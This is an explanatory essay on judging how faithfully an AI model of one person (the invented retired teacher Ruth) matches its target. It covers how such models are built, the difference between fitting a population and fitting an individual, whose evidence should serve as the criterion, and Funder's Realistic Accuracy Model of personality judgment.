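# Measuring how faithfully an AI model represents one person

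## What is a model of one person, and what would make it faithful?

A model of a person is an AI system that predicts or imitates one named individual, its target. For example, it might answer a question or draft a reply to an email as the target probably would. Researchers build such models to stand in for survey respondents, and companies build them to answer mail or to imitate the dead. Some bioethicists want them to help doctors choose treatments for patients who can no longer choose for themselves. A model is faithful to the extent that it matches its target, but it can match well in some respects and poorly in others.

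Ruth, an invented target, is seventy-one and taught chemistry at one school for thirty-four years. She writes short, dry text messages without capital letters. She is shy with strangers and always punctual. On weekdays she does the crossword before breakfast and then walks to the same bakery. Late in her career, the head teacher asked her to raise the exam mark of a school governor's son. She refused, and because of that she didn't get a promotion she wanted. Her daughter has ten years of Ruth's messages, her answers to a long questionnaire and a recorded two-hour interview about her life.

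### The phrase "digital twin"

Many papers would call a model of Ruth her "digital twin", a phrase from engineering. In *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems*, Grieves (2019) recalls presenting the idea in 2002, without a name, as a way to manage a manufactured product through its working life. The physical object has a digital counterpart, and the two exchange information. He called this the Mirrored Spaces Model in 2005 and the Information Mirroring Model in 2006. By 2011 he had settled on "Digital Twin", which John Vickers of NASA had coined.

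Engineers use the term "digital twin" fairly strictly. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) explains that a twin needs a virtual representation of a physical system and a continuous stream of data about that system's current state. A car dashboard that updates from the car's sensors qualifies, but a motionless three-dimensional model of the car does not, however exact it is. A model of Ruth that learned from her old messages would also fail this standard, because Ruth would keep changing after the messages stopped and the model would not. Annoni and colleagues think the term does harm because it gives other systems the credibility of measured engineering models without justification, and because grieving or sick people may take the likeness for more than it is.

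### How to build one

The oldest method needs no language model at all. A statistical predictor learns from many people how their answers to some questions go together with their answers to others, and then applies the pattern to Ruth. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a standard version called ridge regression, which in outline computes

predicted answer = average answer to the question + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

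The x's are facts already on record about Ruth, such as her earlier survey answers, and the w's are weights estimated from other people who answered both the earlier questions and the new one. The "ridge" part keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns in the data do not sway the prediction much. The method takes little computation and is easy to check, but it works only for questions that other people have already answered, and it can't produce text such as a letter.

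A language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, can serve as a model of Ruth. The simplest way to do this is to put material about her into its prompt, the text it reads before responding, with an instruction to respond as she would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life and views, producing transcripts that averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers compared prompts that held the interview, survey answers or both with prompts that held only demographic facts or a paragraph the participant had written. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used Facebook posts instead of interviews. They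 joined each person's posts into one long document and had models fill in a personality questionnaire as that person.

Ten years of messages may be too much for a prompt, and most of them will be irrelevant to any one question. Retrieval therefore searches the archive first. The system converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then places the passages closest to the question in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built a system of this kind on one volunteer's private archive of 72,652 messages, fetching up to five passages for each question. If such a model of Ruth is asked about private schools, it may find something she wrote to her sister in 2019. If she never wrote about them, it has to rely on what people in general tend to think.

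Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. The builder continues its training on Ruth's own writing, which shifts its parameters towards her vocabulary and rhythm, so it will write somewhat like her even when the prompt contains nothing about her. Guo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, because retraining the whole model on the archive made it markedly worse. Fine-tuning can also use other people's data. Park and colleagues trained one model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. This is closer to the statistical predictor, because the model learns how people who talk about their lives in a certain way tend to answer, and learns nothing about how Ruth writes. Builders often combine methods. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) combined a written prompt with retrieval from ten years of one researcher's messages.

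### Four things a model may get right

**Manner of speech** covers word choice, sentence length, punctuation and humour. It is the most visible kind of likeness because a reader can often judge it from a few lines.

**Answers to questions** are what the target would say when asked something specific, such as whether she trusts the courts. The usual test is a held-out question, one whose answer the builder has kept from the model. If the model had been given Ruth's answer, repeating it would show only that it can copy. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, so Park and colleagues also dropped questions that overlapped in substance with others or with the interview. When they tested personality items, they withheld the participant's answers to every item in the same category.

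**Personality traits** are broad, lasting tendencies in how someone thinks, feels and acts. Psychologists most often describe them with the Big Five: openness (curiosity about ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (being orderly and reliable), extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism (being prone to worry and low moods). According to Di Cursi and colleagues, researchers catalogued the words people use to describe one another and found that the descriptions kept falling into five clusters. Each trait is a matter of degree. The questionnaire in their study has twelve items for each trait, sixty in all, and a person's score for a trait is the sum of their ratings on a five-point scale. Ruth would probably score low on extraversion and high on conscientiousness.

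**Values** are what a person considers important and worth protecting. Some values are also commitments, which the person endorses on reflection and will make sacrifices to keep. Ruth's refusal to change the mark expressed a commitment to fairness, or perhaps to honesty. Her walk to the bakery is a habit, which is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little thought about its purpose. She would find another bakery if this one closed.

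Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A model fine-tuned on Ruth's messages might write "oh just give the boy his mark" in lower case, with her dryness, and be wrong about the thing she cared about most. Another might predict her survey answers well but express them in polished paragraphs that no friend would take for hers. Correct trait scores aren't enough either. Many shy, conscientious teachers would have changed the mark, and some would have done so out of conscientiousness, because the head teacher had told them to.

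Experiments also show that a model can match a person in some respects but not others. When Guo and colleagues asked whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones, the volunteer chose big cities outright. The model with fine-tuning alone, which was good at everyday chat, replied that it was "a tough one", described the appeal of both and returned the question. Overall, fine-tuning helped most with style, while retrieval helped most with opinions and preferences. The study used one volunteer and a small language model, so the size of the gap may not generalise. Park and colleagues studied far more people and found that richer material about a person improved predictions of their survey answers and traits, but not of their choices in economic games played for real money.

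A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Annoni and colleagues imagine a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit that correctly predicts his love of photography, but only because many people of his background enjoy it, without using anything about his trips to photograph Venice. A single correct answer isn't enough to distinguish that model from one that draws on his life, but the difference would show on questions where Parfit was unlike other people of his background.

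A model can seem human without being faithful to the person it represents. Brunet (2026) makes this distinction in *Identity from the Outside*, noting that a convincing fictional character seems human without resembling anyone in particular. He also argues against requiring an exact match over long periods. Ruth would not write the same reply twice, so a good model should reproduce the range of things she might say and how likely each one is. This leaves open whether the model should represent Ruth as a teacher at forty or as a pensioner at seventy-one. It also leaves open whether her own account or her friends' should decide what she is like, which is disputed.

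### Matching a population and matching a person

Populations have long been easier to predict than individuals. Dahiya (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, traces this idea to John Graunt and Adolphe Quetelet. In 1662, Graunt showed that deaths in London followed regular patterns in total, though no one could foresee a particular death. Quetelet's "average man" of 1835 was the point around which human measurements cluster. Researchers also began with populations when they first used language models to simulate surveys. Argyle and colleagues gave a model the backgrounds of real respondents, recovered the spread of opinion in many subgroups, and called the results "silicon samples". Researchers tried to reproduce identifiable people only later.

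Success at the first task does not imply success at the second. In a made-up example, five retired teachers rate the statement "schools should set homework every night" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Teacher | Own answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Alan | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bea | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Carl | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Dora | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Model A matches the population perfectly, with an average of 3 and each rating appearing exactly once, but it wrongly puts Ruth in favour of homework and Dora against it. A standard way to detect this failure is correlation, which measures how closely two lists rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that they lie on a perfect rising line, 0 that one gives no straight-line guide to the other, and −1 that one falls steadily as the other rises. The correlation between Model A's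 ratings and the teachers' own is exactly 0. Model B gives everybody the average and uses no information about individual teachers, yet its ratings are off by 1.2 points on average, compared with 1.6 for Model A.

Ahn and colleagues make the same point in general form. Shuffling a model's predictions among the respondents leaves the averages and the spread unchanged but breaks every link between a prediction and an individual. They also distinguish a person's general tendency, such as rating most things higher than other people do, from particular tastes, such as loving jazz and disliking cilantro. A general description of the person helps predict the tendency, but it helps predict the taste for jazz only if it includes something relevant to music. Of 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers, only 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.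 Another 35 compared only averages, and 11 compared both averages and distributions.

The two kinds of fidelity can move in opposite directions. In one comparison by Ahn and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on people's earlier answers made the simulated population look more like a real one, but its members less like the real people. The spread of the model's predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the share of variation that it captured through people's stable, question-specific differences fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports the reverse for a question on immigration. When the model received a quarter of each person's profile instead of an eighth, it got more individuals right, but its answers clustered more on "quite good" and the simulated population became less like the real one.

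A model can be wrong about groups in the same way it can be wrong about individuals. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the pooled answers are exactly right and the groups differ by the right amount, but the differences belong to the wrong groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) makes it a separate requirement that variables relate to each other as they do among real respondents. A model that passed such a test could still be wrong about Ruth.

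### What different uses need

A research panel needs to be accurate about the population as a whole, so errors about Ruth matter little if errors about others cancel them. Even this accuracy is hard to achieve. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

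Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of assistant: tools that learn a person's preferences in order to act for them, and agents that reproduce the person's voice and reasoning. An assistant that books Ruth's trains has to account for her preference for arriving early, but it can write to the railway in any style. One that answers her friends has to sound like her and must not promise anything she wouldn't. Brunet describes a "delegate", a partial copy of a person that handles one task for a fixed time, so its likeness to the person matters only within that task.

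A model of Ruth used as a medical proxy would predict which treatment she would want if she were incapacitated. It would need to reflect her values on a matter she may never have written about, and her prose style would be irrelevant.

Memorial chatbots are nearly the opposite case. Startups build them from emails, photographs and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) describes a small study suggesting that emotional fit, more than factual accuracy, makes them feel real to the bereaved. After Ruth's death, her daughter might accept a chatbot that got wrong which school Ruth taught at, provided it teased her in the right way, and Ruth could not correct the chatbot or her daughter.

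## Who decides what the person is really like?

Suppose Ruth is alive, and a model built from her messages describes her as impatient. Ruth says this is wrong. Her daughter thinks it is right, while a former colleague remembers Ruth giving up her lunch hours to help weak pupils. Judging the model's accuracy requires first choosing which evidence about Ruth to compare it with. Psychologists call that evidence the criterion. It may be a self-report (what Ruth says about herself), an informant report (what someone who knows her says) or a record of what she does. Any of these can mislead, and there is no perfect record to settle disagreements between them.

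Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone built models of people. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by David Funder, describes a period from 1955 to the mid-1980s when researchers largely stopped asking whether people judge one another's personalities correctly. They had no agreed way to tell a correct judgment from an incorrect one. Some thought the question was unanswerable because they could only compare one person's opinion with another's.

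### Constructivism and realism

Constructivism, in Funder's slightly simplified version, holds that there is no concrete reality behind people's ideas of it, so no interpretation can be more accurate than another. On this view, the patient Ruth and the impatient Ruth would both be constructions, and a model's score would measure only how closely the model agreed with whoever the researcher had decided to believe.

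Funder prefers critical realism, the view that every criterion is fallible but some judgments are still better than others. He treats a judgment of someone's personality like a psychological test, checking it by looking for different kinds of evidence that point to the same conclusion. He mainly asks whether judges agree with one another and whether their judgments predict behaviour. If Ruth, her daughter and her colleagues all call her conscientious, she probably is. If she then arrives on time for almost every lesson over the next three terms, that conclusion becomes more likely, though never certain. Rau, Grosz and Back (2025), in *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, likewise assume that there is a truth about a target's traits and that researchers need several kinds of criteria to approximate it.

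This is a good reply as long as the pieces of evidence can be wrong independently of each other. A grudge might lead Ruth's daughter to call her impatient, but it would not make Ruth interrupt people more often in a recording her daughter has never heard. The constructivist's complaint still applies if all the evidence comes from people with the same grudge.

Constructivists also have a point about qualities that consist partly of somebody's opinion. The psychologist Simine Vazire gives examples in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010). Someone who feels extremely proud of who they are has high self-esteem, whatever their friends think. How funny someone is depends on how other people react, not on their own opinion. There is still a fact in both cases, but different people are in a position to know it.

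### What people know about themselves

Ruth knows her fears, hopes and preferences better than anyone else does. She also remembers what she was thinking when she refused to change the governor's son's mark, which no one else could observe. Many researchers go further and treat the target as the best authority on everything. Vazire and Mehl report in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* that 70% of the personality-assessment studies one leading journal published in 2003 used self-reports alone. They also asked 61 people in Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict their own everyday behaviour and that of others they know well. Respondents thought people knew themselves significantly better for all of the 25 behaviours except laughing, including arguing, watching television and talking on the phone.

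This confidence is excessive. Vazire points out that people misremember their own histories, misread their emotional reactions and wrongly predict what will make them happy. They also have a lot at stake in how they see themselves, which could lead them to flatter themselves. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found little sign that people rate themselves more favourably than others rate them. Across 152 samples with 33,033 people, the two kinds of rating for the Big Five personality traits differed on average by only 0.04 standard deviations, a tiny amount compared with how much people vary. People could still be flattering themselves, though, if their friends flatter them by the same amount.

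Vazire's model of self–other knowledge asymmetry predicts which traits people judge more accurately in themselves and which traits others judge more accurately. People should be better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to observe, such as proneness to worry. Others should be better judges of highly desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people find it hard to be neutral about those in themselves. To test the model, Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, collected ratings of 165 participants from the participants themselves, four friends each and up to four strangers.

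The test needed a criterion that came from neither the participants nor their friends, so Vazire used behaviour in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, for example, she had participants give a speech on "What I like and don't like about my body" to a stern experimenter, who told them that experts would evaluate it. Coders then watched the videos for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. Self-ratings matched the laboratory measures better than friends' ratings did for anxiety and self-esteem, but less well for intelligence and creativity. Neither was more accurate for assertiveness and talkativeness, although Vazire had argued that others should be better judges of overt behaviour. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, Beer and Vazire (2017) tested the model by recording 87 people in their daily lives for two days, and found modest effects.

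Friends in Vazire's research rated participants too generously, often more so than the participants rated themselves, but the people they described as most intelligent did tend to score highest. Self-ratings were lower on average but less useful for ranking people by intelligence. Vazire writes for the Association for Psychological Science that some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so their self-views on these traits had almost no relationship to reality. Informants who exaggerate can therefore be useful for comparing people. A researcher would need to know how generous informants usually are before using their ratings to make an absolute statement about Ruth.

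### What other people know

An informant sees the target from outside, which makes some traits easier to judge and others harder. The largest body of evidence comes from *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), which pooled studies of 44,178 targets in 263 samples. The table gives the average correlation between a target's self-rating and one other person's rating of the target. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

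| Trait | Family member | Friend | Work colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Emotional stability | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Funder's chapter translates a correlation of 0.30 into a simplified case where judges correctly place 65 of every 100 people in the upper or lower half on a trait, compared with 50 by guessing. So even friends and relatives often describe a person quite differently from how that person describes themselves.

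How well a rater's view of the target matches the target's own depends more on closeness than on hours spent together. Colleagues may see the target every working day, yet their ratings match the target's own only slightly better than strangers' ratings do. Spouses' ratings match better than parents' do, with a correlation of 0.50 against 0.36 for extraversion. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents rarely see their children among friends and may still picture them as they were when young. Similarly, Ruth's daughter never saw her mother teach or argue with a head teacher.

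Liking the target can also distort a rating. Informants agree relatively poorly about agreeableness, even when they know the target well. Connelly and Ones think this is because how kind someone seems depends partly on how much the informant likes them. Connelly and Ones also describe a study that interviewed married couples about the items on which a person's self-rating differed from their spouse's rating. The most common reasons for the difference were that the two had understood the question differently or had thought of different occasions.

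Averaging several informants reduces errors of this kind. If two informants' ratings correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k informants, meaning how closely it would match the average of another k similar informants, is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Two informants' ratings of the same person typically correlate at about r = 0.30. The average of ten informants' ratings then has a reliability of 10 × 0.30 / (1 + 9 × 0.30), or about 0.81. Friends or relatives rating extraversion agree at around 0.45, so five are enough to reach 0.80. Few studies of AI models are likely to recruit ten acquaintances for every target, and a score based on one friend's opinion will depend heavily on which friend was asked. Connelly and Ones estimate that, without the noise from individual informants, self-ratings and others' ratings would correlate at between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the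 trait. The remaining disagreement arises partly because people and their acquaintances see somewhat different things.

Acquaintances can predict a person's achievement better than the person can. Their ratings of conscientiousness correlated at 0.37 with academic results, compared with 0.23 and 0.17 for self-ratings in two earlier meta-analyses. For job performance, the correlations were 0.23 for acquaintances' ratings and 0.12 for self-ratings. The acquaintances' figures come from only nine samples for academic results and seven for job performance, and many of these acquaintances knew the person at school or work, which might explain their advantage. But Connelly and Ones also mention a study of 97 people in which friends from outside work predicted job performance considerably better than the people themselves did.

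Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, found that self-ratings and others' ratings agreed nearly as much for values as for traits, although values might seem harder to judge because nobody can watch a person value something. The median correlation was 0.47 for four broad groups of values, 0.50 for six value factors specific to the culture they studied, and 0.51 for the Big Five. The W. W. Norton chapter, however, reports that people rate others' behaviour more accurately than their beliefs and values. The level of detail may explain part of the difference. Ruth's friend could easily know that Ruth cares about fairness in general without knowing what she thinks about private schools, and may then assume that Ruth shares the friend's own view. Agreement about values is also limited evidence, because Ruth and her friend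 may both rate fairness as very important to her without either knowing how much she would give up for it.

### What behaviour can settle

Observing behaviour seems to be a way to settle disagreements between Ruth and her friends. If they disagree about how much she talks, a researcher can record her and count how often she does. Vazire and Mehl did this with 79 university students, who wore a small audio recorder for four days. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, which gave about 300 usable clips of each student's waking life. Coders noted whether the student was laughing, arguing, watching television and so on. The students had already rated how often they did each of these things compared with the average person, and friends, parents or partners rated them too.

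Averaged over 20 behaviours, self-ratings and informants' ratings were equally accurate, each correlating at 0.26 with the recordings. A single friend's ratings did almost as well as those of the whole group of informants, at 0.23. The students were better judges of how much they argued, while their informants were better judges of how often they attended class and talked to one person at a time. Using both sources together raised the average correlation to 0.33. Some increase is automatic when a formula with two predictors is fitted to the same people, but each source significantly improved the prediction for seven behaviours, compared with about one expected by chance. Singing and listening to music were among the seven for both sources.

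Recordings also have limits. Arguing appeared in just 0.2% of the clips, so a few chance events could change how a student ranked on it. The method misses silent behaviour and is better at identifying simple acts such as laughing than complex ones such as helping someone or showing respect. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that it doesn't capture how a person experiences their own life.

Circumstances can also force behaviour. Funder contrasts a party, where sociable and shy people act very differently, with a bus, where almost everyone just sits. Ruth was in her classroom at nine o'clock every weekday for thirty-four years, but the job required that of every teacher, so a record of it is weak evidence of what she in particular was like. Major life events are no better as evidence, because losing a job or getting divorced depends partly on other people. Behaviour also needs interpretation. A record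 could show that Ruth refused to change the mark, but not whether she refused out of fairness, fear of being caught or dislike of the governor.

Behaviour is also difficult to collect, so studies of personality judgment rarely use it as a criterion, as Rau and colleagues note. In their app, users watch short videos of strangers and answer questions about them. Some questions ask whether the stranger answered a piece of trivia correctly, which is a modest substitute for behavioural data that doesn't depend on the stranger's opinion of themselves.

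### Why agreement can mislead

Funder's case for realism relies partly on agreement between judges, but judges can agree for bad reasons. Blackman and Funder (1998), in *The Effect of Information on Consensus and Accuracy in Personality Judgment*, had 360 people each watch one of six targets on videotape for 5 to 30 minutes and then describe the target's personality. The correlation between judges' descriptions barely changed, from 0.24 with 5 minutes of tape to 0.26 with 30. Their agreement with the target's self-description rose from 0.21 to 0.27, a statistically significant increase. The effect of watching longer was strong only for the most visible traits, such as those related to extraversion.

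Funder's explanation is that judges' early impressions rest on shared stereotypes. Judges who see a woman in a neat cardigan may all conclude that she is orderly, even if her kitchen is a mess. As they watch her for longer, they drop the stereotype and notice what she is actually like, so their impressions become more accurate while their level of agreement stays about the same.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each judge's rating is the sum of three unrelated parts:

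rating = truth about the target + error shared by all judges + the judge's private error

If 4 of every 100 units of variation in the ratings come from real differences between targets, 21 from shared stereotypes and 75 from private error, any two judges will correlate at (4 + 21)/100 = 0.25, and each will correlate with the truth at √(4/100) = 0.20. If longer observation changes the real differences to 16 units and the stereotypes to 9, the judges still correlate with each other at 0.25, but each judge's correlation with the truth doubles to √(16/100) = 0.40. Adding more judges is no substitute for longer observation, because averaging cancels private errors but not shared ones. In the original case, the average rating could not correlate with the truth above √(4/25) = 0.40, however many judges were added.

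The meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Strangers' ratings of openness correlate at 0.30 with other strangers' ratings but at only 0.12 with the target's own. For agreeableness, the figures are 0.27 and 0.09. Stereotypes may not be the only cause. The strangers had often watched the same short episode of the target's behavior, and the targets could be wrong about themselves. Blackman and Funder's experiment has a similar weakness because it measured accuracy against self-descriptions, and it had only six targets.

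Agreement among judges still has some value. Bjornsdottir (2021) writes in *Consensus enables accurate social judgments* that agreement is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient, and that there are reasons to expect people to agree more often on informative cues than on uninformative ones. Blackman and Funder found that agreement became a better guide to accuracy as judges saw more of the person they were judging.

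The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI models. If five language models read Ruth's messages and all describe her as precise and reserved, their agreement may be little better evidence than one model's description. The models have learned from much of the same text, including the same clichés about chemistry teachers, and any gap in her messages affects all of them. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if it persisted after a researcher removed every sign of her profession, or if the same models correctly described a chemistry teacher who was slapdash and loud.

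### Scoring a model against its own source

A model's score can mislead when the evidence used to build the model comes from the same source as the evidence used to score it. Suppose Ruth thinks she is cold, although everyone who knows her finds her warm. She describes herself as cold in both an interview and a questionnaire. A model built from the interview predicts her questionnaire answers and scores very well, partly because it has learned her mistake. A model that correctly represented her as warm would score lower.

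Holding questions back does not solve this, because the self-image that shaped the interview also shapes the answers to those questions. Psychologists call the resulting overlap shared method variance. Vazire and Mehl found that it had confounded earlier comparisons of self-knowledge with other people's knowledge. Self-ratings did better than acquaintances' ratings when the criterion was the target's own reports of daily life, but acquaintances did at least as well and often better when it was behaviour in the laboratory. In one such laboratory study, also described in W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, acquaintances' judgments had an average correlation of 0.44 with coded behaviour, compared with 0.28 for self-judgments.

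Most of the evidence on AI models is open to the same doubt. Park's team, for example, both built and scored their models largely on what participants said about themselves. If the models learned how people describe themselves better than how they act, that would explain why richer material did not help the models predict choices in the money games. But the games differ from surveys in other ways too, so the result does not prove this explanation. The well-known comparison between friends' ratings and predictions from Facebook Likes calls for similar care, since it measured accuracy mainly against the targets' own questionnaire answers.

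Scoring can also be circular when it relies on other people. A model built from the daughter's stories about Ruth will probably do well if the daughter scores it. The circularity is harmless when the goal is to predict a self-report. A company that needs to know how Ruth would fill in a survey should score its model against her survey answers, but it should not treat that score as evidence of what she is like.

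### One target, three scores

To see how much the criterion can matter, imagine two models of Ruth. One learned from her two-hour interview, and the other from descriptions by several of her friends. Both rate four statements about her from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (very true). Ruth rates herself on the same statements, and so does a friend who had no part in building either model. A researcher who has never met Ruth also rates her after listening to two weeks of recordings.

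| Statement | Ruth | Friend | Recordings | Interview model | Friends model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is punctual | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She worries a lot | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| She talks a lot | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| She gives her time to others | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

A simple score is the average gap between a model's ratings and the criterion, so lower is better. Against Ruth's own account, the interview model is off by 0.25 points and the friends model by 1.75. Against the friend's account, the two scores are swapped. Against the recordings, the interview model is off by 1.5 points and the friends model by 0.5. Either model could therefore appear far better than the other in a paper, depending on the criterion. If the statement about punctuality had been the only one, both models would have had perfect scores.

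The recordings can reasonably overrule Ruth's own rating of how talkative she is, because talking is easy to hear and count. The friend and the researcher also both rated her worry a 2, but worry is hard to hear, and Ruth may hide it from her friends. Since both could have missed it, their ratings are not two independent pieces of evidence that she worries little.

### Combining the evidence

It is better to choose the criterion separately for each claim the model makes. For worry, Vazire's findings support using Ruth's own rating of 5. For talkativeness, the recordings are a good guide, and her friend's rating agrees with them. Giving time to others is a flattering quality, so Ruth's modest 2 and her friend's glowing 5 are both suspect. If the recordings captured her helping people several times a week, their 4 is probably the best available figure. By this mixed criterion, the interview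 model is off by 1.25 points and the friends model by 0.75.

Whoever makes these choices has to make them before seeing how the models perform, or they could pick the mixture that favours the model they prefer. They should also publish the separate ratings, because a total can hide an important error. The friends model has the better total, but it is 2 points too low on worry, the statement Ruth knows most about. That error could matter more than everything else if the model is used to decide which medical news to break to her gently.

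Averaging all the sources would be easier, but it assumes that each deserves equal weight on every question. Connelly and Ones found that a self-rating and one acquaintance's rating contributed about equally to predicting a person's first impression on strangers, but that self-ratings added relatively little to an acquaintance's rating when predicting grades and job performance. An average also hides the difference between a person everyone rates 3 and one who rates herself 1 but whose friends rate her 5.

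The choice of informants needs as much care as their number. A colleague, a sister and a neighbour will share fewer mistakes than three colleagues, because they see Ruth in different settings. Where possible, the criterion should come from people and documents that were not used to build the model. Behaviour is most useful when Ruth had a real choice and other people would have chosen differently. A single study is unlikely to manage all of this. Funder, quoted by Rau and colleagues, advises researchers "to gather as many criteria as you can" and to make sure that the field as a whole does not depend on one or two.

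In some cases, the model's purpose determines whose view of the person to use. A medical proxy has to match what Ruth would want for herself, so the natural criterion is what she says while she still can, as in studies of how well relatives predict patients' treatment wishes. A model meant to predict how she will behave on a committee needs evidence from colleagues and past meetings, even if she wouldn't recognise herself in it. If the purpose doesn't settle the question and Ruth and her friends disagree, a researcher can report both scores and say whose view each reflects.

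## How does a judge come to read a person correctly?

A low score can show that a judge is wrong about Ruth without showing why. The judge may have had too little evidence, or had plenty and misinterpreted it. In 1995 David Funder proposed the Realistic Accuracy Model, which sets out what has to happen before someone can judge a personality trait correctly. The model assumes that traits are real, so judgments about them can be right or wrong.

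### The four stages

Funder names four stages: relevance, availability, detection and utilisation. In his chapter for W. W. Norton, he illustrates them with the example of judging someone's courage from a rescue from a burning house. A colleague trying to judge Ruth's honesty is an equally good example.

First, Ruth has to do something relevant to honesty. For most of her career nobody asks her to mark unfairly, so she marks much as a less honest teacher would. Then the head teacher asks her to raise the mark of the governor's son, and she refuses.

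The refusal also has to be available to the colleague. If it happens behind a closed door and Ruth never mentions it, he cannot use it. If the door is open and he is standing in the corridor, he could hear it, but he still has to detect it. He may be busy with his timetable and notice only that voices are raised.

Finally, he has to utilise what he heard, which means remembering it and interpreting it correctly. He might decide that Ruth dislikes the governor, or that she is stubborn. He learns about her honesty only if he concludes that she won't misreport a pupil's work, even when refusing puts her at a disadvantage.

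A failure at any stage breaks the chain. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or about 41% of the time. The 80% is an illustration and not an estimate of how well people do. Letzring, in a handbook chapter also called *The Realistic Accuracy Model* (2019), likewise treats the stages as necessary and multiplicative.

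All four stages have to succeed, so the chain can never succeed more often than its weakest stage, even if the stages influence one another. If relevant behaviour is available to the colleague only 10% of the time and the other stages stay at 80%, the chain succeeds about 5% of the time. Perfect interpretation (utilisation) would increase that to only 6%, while raising availability to 80% would increase it to 41%. Funder complains that attempts to improve judgment have concentrated on teaching people to reason better, which helps only with utilisation. He gives the example of a boss who loses his temper at bad news, so his employees hide their mistakes and he misjudges them however well he reasons.

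The colleague could also be right about Ruth without the four stages, by assuming that she is honest because most teachers are. Psychologists call this normative accuracy, which means being right about someone because one is right about people in general. Distinctive accuracy means being right about how someone differs from people in general, and except for lucky guesses, it depends on the four stages.

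### Good judges and good targets

Funder groups the factors that make accuracy more or less likely, which he calls moderators, under four headings: the judge, the target, the trait and the information. Each affects accuracy through one or more of the stages.

Psychologists first looked for good judges, who should be skilled at detection and utilisation, but had trouble finding them. People who judged well for one trait or in one setting often did badly for another trait or in another setting. Later research has found some differences between judges. In *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities*, people who were better at recognising emotions also judged distinctive traits somewhat better. Funder describes a study in which women judged personality more accurately than men overall, but only because they had a better idea of what the average person is like.

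Targets seem to matter more than judges. Funder cites a study of 380 people by Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz, in which distinctive accuracy varied far more between targets (a standard deviation of 0.20) than between judges (0.04). *Searching for the Open Book* (Lewis, 2014) found a similar but smaller gap among 212 students who held short conversations in pairs and then rated each other. For each point by which a target's self-rating differed from the average person's, the partner's rating moved by only 0.13 points on average. The standard deviation of that figure was 0.20 between targets and 0.08 between judges. A judge one standard deviation better than average would therefore reach 0.21, while a target one standard deviation more readable than average would reach 0.33. For a target one standard deviation less readable than average, the figure would be −0.07, meaning that partners learned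 nothing useful about what set that person apart.

This doesn't hold for every kind of judgment. When Lewis had the students judge each other's changing feelings, targets varied in how readable they were about as much as judges varied in accuracy. For specific thoughts, the judges varied more. Students whose traits were easy to read did not tend to have readable feelings or thoughts, so being an "open book" may not be a single quality. The method matters too. Lewis cites an analysis of thought-reading studies in which targets varied more when people met face to face, but judges varied more when they watched recordings of strangers.

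According to Funder, people who are easy to read behave consistently and tend to be psychologically well adjusted, and acquaintances from different parts of their lives describe them similarly. In Lewis's study, students who worried about making a bad impression were slightly harder to read, with correlations of about −0.15. Ruth's shyness with strangers could also make her harder to read, though her friends of thirty years have had time to get to know her despite it.

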